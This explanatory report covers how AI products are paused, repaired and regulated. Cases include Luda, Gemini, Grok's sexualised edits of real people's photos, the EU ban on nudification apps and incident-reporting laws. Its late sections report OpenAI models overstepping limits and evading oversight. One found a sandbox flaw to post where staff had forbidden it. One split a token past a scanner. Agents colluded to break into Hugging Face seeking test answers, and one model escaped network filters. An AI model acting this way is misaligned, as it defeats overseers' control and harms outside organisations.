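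Scatter Lab had already tried to patch Luda with a list of banned words, and no filter could have supplied the missing consent. South Korean companies may no longer have the option of patching in such cases. In January 2025 the country's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model it had built on personal information obtained without users' consent (PIPC, 2025). Google's repair was between a patch and a rebuild, with a new image model in the same app.

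Before testing the repair, the company should write down what test result would keep the product suspended. Raghavan promised to improve Gemini "significantly" and test it extensively, but a company can claim to have done that whatever the tests find. Scatter Lab's target of 99% safe replies was better because Luda could have missed it, but it was lenient. If each reply carried the same independent risk, a person who received 300 replies would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe reply at the 99% target, and about a 73% chance at the 99.56% Luda achieved (1 − 0.9956^300). The random sample also didn't show what a hostile user could have got Luda to say.

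A developer can set a stricter condition for a product's return without running an enormous test. If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 independently chosen prompts, the developer can be about 95% confident that its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.1%. Google could have required this result from Gemini on prompts for historical scenes, and again on harmless requests that the old version had refused.

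Testing both matters because a repair can overcorrect. A chatbot that changes the subject whenever someone mentions lesbians would never give a hateful reply about them, so it could score perfectly on safety. Microsoft's Zo did roughly this when users mentioned the Middle East. The table uses examples from Raghavan and Axios to show how staff might check a repaired image generator.

| Request | Right result | Gemini's fault in February 2024 | Possible overcorrection |
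|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone walking a dog", made repeatedly | People of varied appearance | None, since the tuning was meant for such requests | People of one ethnicity every time |
| "A white veterinarian with a dog" and "a Black teacher in a classroom" | The person requested | Frequent refusals to draw white people | Accepting the first request and refusing the second |
| A judge from the 18th century | A historically plausible person | Variety that contradicted the historical setting | Refusal of all historical scenes |

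When the product passes, the company can reopen it to a small group. Google started with paying subscribers. Critics could still pay for a month and try to embarrass the company again, so this stage was a tougher test than a preview for invited partners would have been. 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reports that Google later extended the feature to free users.

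The company also needs to be able to suspend the product again, which can become harder as a relaunch succeeds. In February 2024, Google had to stop generating images of people only in the Gemini app. By the time free users got the feature back, Google had also added it to Gmail, Docs, Slides and other office software, so another pause would interrupt far more people's work. Scatter Lab, by contrast, gained direct control over accounts when it left Messenger for its own platform, so it could penalise an abusive user without suspending everyone.

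### What a useful postmortem contains

A postmortem should let outsiders work out which requests would have failed and why. It needs a timeline that includes when staff first learned of the problem, and an estimate of how many people were affected. It should identify the change or component at fault, give the evidence, and explain why the tests before release missed the problem. It should list each repair with a date and someone responsible, so that readers can check later whether the company carried it out. If staff still don't understand part of the failure, they should say so in the postmortem.

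Raghavan's account explains the cause well enough for a reader to predict that the old Gemini might get an 18th-century judge wrong but handle a modern dog walker properly. He did not explain why nobody had caught the historical errors before launch or who had approved the feature. He wrote that the model became too cautious "over time", but the public had been using the feature for only three weeks, and he gave no reason for the change. OpenAI was more forthcoming about its sycophantic GPT-4o update, admitting which test it had lacked. xAI's explanation of Grok's posts in July 2025 was more specific than Google's, with a timeline and the three instructions it blamed, but neither company showed readers the evidence for its diagnosis.

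If a postmortem would still fit after its product's name was replaced with another, it has explained nothing about the incident. Pichai's list of improvements would suit almost any failed launch, although he was writing to staff and may have given them details elsewhere. Kim's comparison with a child would suit any chatbot that had offended someone. Oh argues that such comparisons also shift responsibility from the developers to everyone who has talked to the bot.

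General remarks about AI can have the same effect. Raghavan wrote that all large language models sometimes get things wrong, which is true but had little to do with pictures that resulted from Google's own tuning. He was more candid when he wrote that he couldn't promise Gemini would never produce offensive results again. No developer could honestly make that promise, so a postmortem that includes it is less trustworthy.

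### When critics don't want a repair

Repairing a suspended product assumes that it should come back. To tell whether critics want the product fixed or ended, a company can consider whether they would still object to a version that worked perfectly.

Hospitals used a program made by Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. After investigations found flaws in its predictions, Epic rebuilt it with different inputs and advised hospitals to train it on their own data, Johnson and colleagues report. The program's critics would probably have welcomed an improved version. But greater accuracy would not have satisfied the Brooklyn tenants who fought their landlord's plan to control entry to their building with facial recognition, because they didn't want their faces scanned at their front door.

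An AI association urged Scatter Lab to improve its chatbot Luda and release it again, while some experts wanted the company to end the service, according to *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy* (Choi). Better data and new consent could answer the complaints about hate speech and privacy, but not Oh's main objection, which is to the decision to create an obliging young woman for the public to talk to. Scatter Lab had filtered its original data to fit the character, removing conversations about military service and professional work. The ethics checklist it published in August 2022 addressed sexual harassment in one vague sentence.

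Scatter Lab's product chief said that most of the developers were women, that they thought they would be better at creating a female character, and that their main target audience was teenage girls and young women. Oh finds this explanation inadequate and notes that the chief executive, the co-founders and most of the engineers were men.

Kim argued that Luda should return because people missed it. One user wrote that Luda had wished them a happy birthday when even their parents had not. The company had an obvious interest in quoting such letters, and the letters can't establish how many users felt this way. Still, they are a reason to count users' loss as a real harm when a company abandons a product. They also strengthen the case against bringing Luda back, because a person with no other friend is badly placed to judge whether the company behind Luda deserves their trust.

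A decision to abandon a system may not last, since its owner keeps the software, data and staff. PredPol, a crime-prediction company, renamed itself Geolitica after losing Los Angeles as a customer, and changed its slogan from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing". In 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, acquired its intellectual property, and Johnson and colleagues found that SoundThinking still maintained versions of the prediction software. Critics who searched only for the name PredPol would have missed both the rebranding and the acquisition, so they also need to track contracts and who owns the code.

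A company can also carry an old problem into a new product. After Luda, Scatter Lab made Zeta, a separate app for chatting with invented characters. According to Jie (2025), in *Gen Z picks Zeta*, it had overtaken ChatGPT as South Korea's most-used AI chatbot by November 2025. A reporter who tried Zeta for Asia Economy's *Mainly Used by Teens and Young Adults* found profanity and vulgar language rampant on the app, which is open to anyone aged 14 or over.

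## What governments can require, restrict or block

Most of the companies described so far halted their own products and chose when to bring them back. A government can also stop an AI product, but it usually needs a law that covers the product and evidence that someone has broken that law. In January 2026, regulators in Europe, Asia and North America acted against Grok at the same time because it was producing sexualised images. X, the social network where Grok posts, restricted the image feature within 16 days. Eleven months later, the European Commission still hadn't decided whether X had broken the law.

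### What Grok's image feature allowed

In 2025, xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Other mainstream chatbots block pornographic images, Newsday reports. On 29 December, X began letting users edit real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. People could ask Grok to alter a picture a stranger had posted, with requests such as "remove her clothes" (quoted in SpaceDaily). Grok often complied and posted the result publicly on X, where the person in the photo could see it.

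The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies harmful online content, estimated that Grok posted 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok had posted publicly, and classified them with the help of AI. It counted 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and applied that share to the total.

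With a sample that large, the sampling error in the main estimate would be only about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on about 100 images in the sample. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, and the software may also have misjudged people's ages.

The New York Times (2026) made a separate, deliberately conservative estimate that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. Its count was lower partly because it covered nine days and left out men and children. Neither total counts crimes, since a sexualised image can show someone in a bikini, and an image can't show whether the person in it consented. Both also leave out anything that users made privately.

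X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January. A paywall means fewer people can abuse a feature and makes them easier to trace, but paying users can still make the same images. On 14 January, X added technical restrictions on undressing people. The next day, Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, relayed X's assurance that the Grok account could no longer create intimate images of people. The assurance covered only the account on X. The standalone Grok app continued to undress real people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

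Later reports cast doubt on whether the January restrictions worked. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly. The Reuters tests are stronger evidence that the restrictions had failed, because an old image that stays online doesn't prove that Grok would still make a new one. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had absorbed xAI by then and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It told investors that the legal risks connected with Grok exceeded €460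 million.

### National blocks

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed a day later. Both restored access within a month, after X promised more safeguards. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists Britain, France, India, Japan and the Philippines among the other countries that investigated, demanded the removal of images or temporarily blocked the chatbot.

A government can block a website in days because it only has to order internet providers to stop carrying the traffic, without establishing how the software failed. But a block cuts off people who use the product harmlessly, and it has no effect abroad, where someone could still use Grok to digitally undress an Indonesian woman in a photo.

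Governments can also use blocks to protect themselves. In 2025, Grok posted vulgar remarks about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, and his late mother. Newsday reports that prosecutors in Ankara called the posts a threat to public order and that a criminal court ordered the telecommunications authority to restrict access.

### Britain's investigation

Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January, gave it until Friday to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation the following Monday. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom judges whether a platform assessed the risk before making a major change, took suitable steps to keep illegal images from users, and removed such images quickly once it knew about them. Ofcom doesn't tell platforms which posts to delete.

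On 3 February, Ofcom explained that the Act did not cover much of what Grok did. The Act applies to services where users share material with one another, to search services and to publishers of pornography. If Grok posted an illegal image on X, Ofcom could investigate X for letting it spread, but it could not investigate the creation of the same image by a user alone in the Grok app. Ofcom was still considering whether xAI had broken a separate rule requiring age checks for pornography. Another law, aimed at users, made it an offence from 6 February for a person in Britain to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent.

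In February, Ofcom announced an audit in which its researchers would test Grok using their own accounts and devices on X, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). In September, Ofcom (2026) warned all platforms that they had weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes.

On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and the handling of complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that some accounts without age checks had been able to see pornography on X, and that X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. The fault had little to do with the reports about Grok. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional notice, which sets out its case and lets the company reply before a final decision. It promised another update by the end of the year.

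### The European Commission's investigation

The Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) also lists a duty that resembles a release review. X had to send the Commission a special risk assessment before introducing any Grok function that would greatly change the risks on its platform.

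In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If Grok counts as part of X's service, as she argues, the missing assessments should be fairly easy to prove. X could argue that xAI runs Grok as a separate service, so the Commission has to settle that point first.

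IT-Online reports that the Commission sent X questions about Grok on 19 September 2025, more than three months before the editing feature appeared, and that some concerned the chatbot's antisemitic posts that summer. In January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep all internal records about Grok until at least the end of the year, according to Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk's Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026). Such an order prevents a company from destroying evidence during an investigation, but it doesn't protect anyone from the product.

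The Commission had reached no decision by 3 December. Its other cases suggest that this pace is normal. It took two years to fine X €120 million, partly over blue check marks it considered deceptive. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's corrective measures seven months after the fine. In a case against Meta over scam advertisements, the Commission took from April 2024 to December 2026 to publish even preliminary findings.

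Vergnolle warns that if the Commission can't enforce the law over images of child abuse, it will struggle with more disputed harms such as disinformation. She also describes intense pressure from the US government to enforce the DSA less strictly. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department supported X's attempt to annul the €120 million fine in September 2026. X's challenge gives officials a reason to be careful, because a court could overturn a rushed decision. But caution does not by itself explain why the Commission needs so long to establish whether X wrote a risk assessment.

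### Privacy regulators and private lawsuits

Data protection law can apply when software makes an image from someone's photo, even if nobody shares the image, so it covers some of the private use that the Online Safety Act misses. Italy's privacy regulator warned about Grok on 8 January. Its British and Irish counterparts opened investigations in February, and the British one covers both X and xAI.

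Canada's privacy commissioner was the first to finish investigating. On 11 June he found that the Grok deepfakes had violated Canadian privacy law, according to The Canadian Press' *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026).

Victims can also sue. After Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, criticised Musk and Grok, users prompted Grok to make sexualised images of her. She says one video showed her being chloroformed before a sexual assault. In June she brought a claim for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July she asked the court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" against further images of her. Her lawyers argue that xAI is responsible because of how it built and trained the chatbot. If the court agrees, other victims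 could use the argument against other developers. An order limited to images of Asato would not require xAI to protect anyone else, but a filter that recognised one person might be harder to build than a general restriction.

Vergnolle cites lawsuits with broader accusations, including that xAI failed to use standard safeguards and trained its model on child sexual abuse material. The courts have yet to decide these claims. She also links to a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value.

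### What each legal tool can do

The tools differ in what officials have to prove and in how much of the product they can stop.

| Tool | Example | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover under the DSA, or the greater of £18 million and 10% of worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act | Makes a breach expensive | The product can keep running while the case continues |
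| Interim order | The Commission can order urgent measures under the DSA before it reaches a final decision | Contains serious harm early | Officials need initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk |
| Blocking or loss of services | A British court can order internet providers to block a site, or payment firms and advertisers to leave it | Cuts off users or income | Harmless uses stop too |
| Withdrawal or recall of a model | The Commission can require this under the EU AI Act | Can affect every product that uses the model | Nobody can reliably recall copies that people have downloaded |
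| Ban on a kind of product | The EU's ban on nudification apps | Makes supplying the product illegal | Authorities still have to find and stop the suppliers |

Interim orders can work quickly. In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in the country for about four weeks. The European Commission would have found it harder to justify an urgent order over Grok, because X had announced technical restrictions 12 days before the Commission opened its case. Evidence that those restrictions didn't work would have made an order easier to justify.

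Ofcom needs a court order to block a site. The court must find that the order is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm in Britain. It can act before Ofcom's investigation ends, but Ofcom says the law sets "a high bar". Because of the effect on free expression, Ofcom doesn't expect to use the power routinely.

The EU AI Act gives the Commission stronger powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as Grok and ChatGPT. It can demand documents, test a model and require its provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency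 requirements* (2026).

Those powers don't create a rule against offensive answers. The Act requires providers to document their models, respect copyright and, for the most powerful models, assess and reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole. Recalling a chatbot because it insulted a football club would be hard to justify. There would be a stronger case for recalling a model that reliably produced illegal images of real people, but removing one feature might be enough.

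### The EU ban on nudification apps

On 2 December 2026, the EU banned AI systems that digitally undress people without their consent. The ban was part of a package of changes to the AI Act. The Commission proposed the original version in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, later adopted the final version, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

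The AI Act ban covers systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material (text quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Companies may not supply a system designed to generate such material. They also may not supply a general image generator if users can predictably and repeatedly get such material from it and the company lacks adequate safeguards.

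The rule on general image generators is the one that could apply to Grok. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that safeguards must keep up with the best available methods and account for foreseeable attempts at evasion. When users report a way around a safeguard, the provider must take reasonable steps to correct it. A provider that ignored public guides to evading its filters would therefore struggle to defend itself. Providers don't have to show that misuse is impossible, and they may still develop a model that can make nude images.

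But the ban doesn't cover partly nude pictures that leave intimate parts hidden. It could allow a generated image of a stranger in an ordinary bikini, but would probably prohibit one in a transparent bikini. Many of the 3 million images in the CCDH's estimate may therefore fall outside the ban, though data protection law could still apply to them. The narrow definition protects uses such as virtual clothes fitting and non-realistic art, but it also excludes some of the humiliating images that made Grok notorious.

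AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies automated systems, warned in April that a ban could restrict open-source AI too much. It argued that developers who take reasonable precautions shouldn't be liable when someone else bypasses those precautions. The final law partly addresses this objection by requiring only measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system. Authorities must still decide what a developer should do about copies it no longer controls.

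NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. The other, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have closed. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. Few of the operators had closed merely because they faced a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, though it was too early to tell whether enforcement would work.

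The Commission is also approaching the companies that help people find these sites. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* announced questions to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta about how they prevent the spread of such apps. An operator can run its website anonymously, but it still needs customers to find it, and regulators can reach Apple and Google through their staff and offices in Europe.

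Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another ban when it had not enforced its existing rules against X. Her objection is strongest for Grok on X, which the DSA already covers. Small nudification sites don't face the DSA's special duties for very large platforms, so the ban gives authorities a more direct way to act against them.

### Which failures companies must report

Some laws require developers to report failures to the authorities but don't require them to halt the product. For developers of powerful general-purpose models, the main ones are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A voluntary Code of Practice adds detailed deadlines to the EU's rules.

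| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury caused by tampering with or stealing a model, or by loss of control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
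| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Broadly the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations, to the AI Office | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights; under the Code, serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" under the Act. Under the Code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | Duty from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

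Most offensive output falls far below these thresholds. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Tay's Holocaust denial, Galactica's invented papers, Gemini's historical pictures and Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 would not have qualified. Even a death that followed long conversations with a chatbot would not count in California unless it resulted from one of the listed causes, such as a loss of control over the model.

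The EU's definition is wider because it includes breaches of fundamental rights. Grok's sexualised images of real people could meet it, since they may have violated privacy and data protection laws. xAI has signed the Code's safety and security chapter, which would give it 15 days to report such an incident. The feature ran for 16 days before X added technical restrictions, so a company could report on time and still not tell the AI Office until the worst of the problem was ending.

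The EU has a further reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those that help choose job applicants. An ordinary chatbot would not usually count as high-risk. The duty will have little effect until the main rules for high-risk systems apply, from 2 December 2027 in most cases.

These reports will add little to the public record of AI failures, because California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymized summaries.

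### The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, although there had been no scandal over their output. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. It restored both models on 1 July.

Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. US officials have traditionally applied them to goods such as weapons parts and advanced computer chips. Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. This may explain why Anthropic withdrew the models completely instead of just blocking users abroad, since an online service can't easily check every customer's nationality.

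The government was concerned about national security, particularly the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. Spies or criminals could use such a model to attack faster than human defenders could respond. In April, Anthropic had limited an earlier version of Mythos to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and it released Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The government and the company therefore disagreed less about whether the risk existed than about whether the safeguards were good enough for a public release.

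Later that month, White House officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, whose abilities they considered similar. OpenAI released it as a restricted preview, and the government approved access one customer at a time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company did not want this to become the long-term arrangement.

Critics objected mainly to the process. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, a political group that supports AI safety rules, called it "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". He accepted that a government should be able to recall a dangerous product, but wanted it to do so openly and fairly. The Commerce Department had issued a legal order to one company, while the White House had pressured another over a comparable model. In an executive order the same month, the president asked developers to submit their models voluntarily for up to 30 days before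 release and said that the order created no licensing requirement. An October analysis in Lawfare nevertheless described the result as a licensing system in practice.

Governments have a reasonable case for acting quickly and keeping some details secret when a model might help attackers. Publishing the exact weakness that worried officials could make an attack easier. But the government could publish its general criteria, name the official responsible and explain how to appeal without revealing how to attack anything. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the voluntary framework. Without that information, developers can't tell in advance which models the government will stop or what fixes would satisfy it.

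### How the speeds compare

X restricted Grok's editing feature long before any investigation reached a decision. The table counts from the feature's launch on 29 December 2025.

| Event | Date | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|
| X limits the feature to paying users | 9 January 2026 | 11 |
| Indonesia blocks Grok | 10 January | 12 |
| Ofcom opens its investigation | 12 January | 14 |
| X adds technical restrictions | 14 January | 16 |
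| The European Commission opens its investigation | 26 January | 28 |
| Canada's privacy commissioner finds a breach | 11 June | 164 |
| Ofcom narrows its case, with no provisional decision | 14 October | 289 |
| The EU's nudification ban takes effect | 2 December | 338 |
| The Commission's case remains undecided | 3 December | 339 |

The CCDH estimated that Grok posted about 270,000 sexualised images a day before the first restriction. The fastest finding by a regulator came five months too late to prevent them. Johnson and colleagues found similar delays when courts or agencies had to enforce an abandonment.

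However, X was under legal pressure when it acted. It introduced the paywall on the day of Ofcom's deadline for an explanation, and the technical restrictions two days after Ofcom opened its investigation and four days after Indonesia's block. It is unclear from the timing which of these mattered, or whether bad publicity would have been enough. But the lack of a regulator's decision at that point does not mean that X acted on its own initiative.

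The withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows that a government can move as fast as a company when it doesn't first have to prove that anyone broke the law. Acting without that proof also raises the risk of stopping a product without good reason. Ofcom's slower process lets X see the evidence and respond, which matters when the possible penalty is a tenth of the company's worldwide revenue.

A regulator could combine the two by ordering a short, narrow restriction early and taking longer to decide on the fine. For Grok, that might have meant suspending edits to photographs of real people until X had shown its safeguards worked, while leaving the rest of the chatbot available. X's own restrictions were similar in scope, but X could loosen them at any time, and no outside body had to test them first. A binding order could have required outside testing before the feature returned.

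## When the model still in development is paused

Anyone could use Grok, so Ofcom's researchers could plan to test it with their own accounts. Regulators have no such access to a model that a company is still training. In 2026, OpenAI repeatedly stopped work on unreleased models, and Anthropic cut its internal tests off from the internet. Both companies were reacting to AI agents that had gone beyond their instructions, sometimes into other organisations' computers, rather than to offensive output.

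OpenAI announced these halts without naming the people who ordered them. Under its Preparedness Framework, an advisory group recommends safeguards and executives accept or reject them.

### A pause inside OpenAI

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI let some staff use an unreleased model designed to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model's part in a public programming contest. Staff told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest rules asked for results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated computer where it worked, and posted its results to GitHub. In another task, it split a login token in two to get it past a security scanner.

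OpenAI paused staff access to the model. It built new tests from the model's failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. Before restoring limited access, staff recreated situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. That rating was too lenient in at least one case, where the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop. The command failed because it timed out.

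OpenAI revealed the pause on 20 July, several weeks after access had resumed. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for pausing and publishing the details. But he objected that monitoring and better memory for instructions make incidents rarer but still leave a model that will break rules to finish a task.

### The Hugging Face incident

On the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators were connecting other models to a much more serious incident. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. The agents, which were supposed to work separately and offline, found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many were looking for answers to the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*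 (2026). METR (2026) investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and counted roughly 1,200 agents using an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the managers who handled it did not understand the significance of what that team had seen. Staff rebuilt the affected service and resumed the tests, but by 8 July the agents were online again. The break-in at Hugging Face began within days.

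Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests that day. They traced the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July and announced the finding on 21 July. OpenAI also isolated the research model that had done most of the damage, and halted research jobs in which its leading models could run code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each type of job to decide whether it could safely resume.

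### Astra and the August slowdown

In early August, OpenAI tested Astra, a model it planned to release, and found a large improvement in its hacking ability. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if the company does not plan to release it.

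The next day OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Some work continued, and each paused activity could resume once it met the rules. The company gave the news to Axios first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the pause possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

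On 18 August, OpenAI revealed a broader halt. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while staff strengthened the research environment, tested it with attacks and extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause in the past tense, so it had probably begun by 4 August, before the finding about Astra. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold because OpenAI wanted more evidence from smaller runs that the safeguards worked and that the models behaved as intended.

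OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating but concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release. Part of the evidence came from a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with impossible or very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI designed both the test and the training, and a model that avoids one familiar kind of cheating may still find another.

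When it released Astra, OpenAI at first limited the most advanced hacking functions to selected testers. It also warned that the safeguards might stop legitimate jobs, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports. Like a chatbot's over-refusals, these interruptions inconvenience harmless users to protect against rare dangerous behaviour.

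### The pause of 20 September to 1 October

On 20 September, another internal research model escaped its network restrictions. It was supposed to answer research questions from a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot service.

Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In August, OpenAI had said staff should pause any activity that triggered a highest-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert had that priority,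 staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. It said it had relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet, and that the incident had exposed a gap in its controls. Work could resume after staff had confirmed the repair and tried again to break through the restrictions. OpenAI would not resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new run with better alignment training instead.

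OpenAI later dated the whole pause from 20 September to 1 October, a period of 11 days.

### GPT-6.1 Astra is shelved

On 28 September, while training was paused, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

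OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 and did not publish the score the model would have needed for release. In November it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. Outsiders therefore know that GPT-6.1 failed and its successor passed, but not how much their results differed. A company that abandons a failed model and releases another under a new number can avoid explaining what it fixed, although retraining may also be a better remedy for a deceptive model than adding filters.

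### New rules for continuing

In response to the September incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring staff to write structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. The company wants these documents eventually to become safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It admits that it can't yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each more capable model may behave in new ways.

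The failed run shows that a safety case can be useful even when it is wrong. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption failed, which gave staff a definite reason to stop, but the second held, and the alert arrived within 15 minutes. Detecting an escape helps little if staff cannot then stop the run, so a complete safety case would also need evidence that they can.

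OpenAI now keeps frontier training off the live internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached it, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI also tests the containment by having its strongest models attack it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. The number of different routes they found is a reason to doubt that the tests have found them all.

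A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The internal stage matters because OpenAI's usual release tests had missed the behaviour of its long-running model. Staff who use a model for real work can discover such faults, but they may also give it access to company code and accounts.

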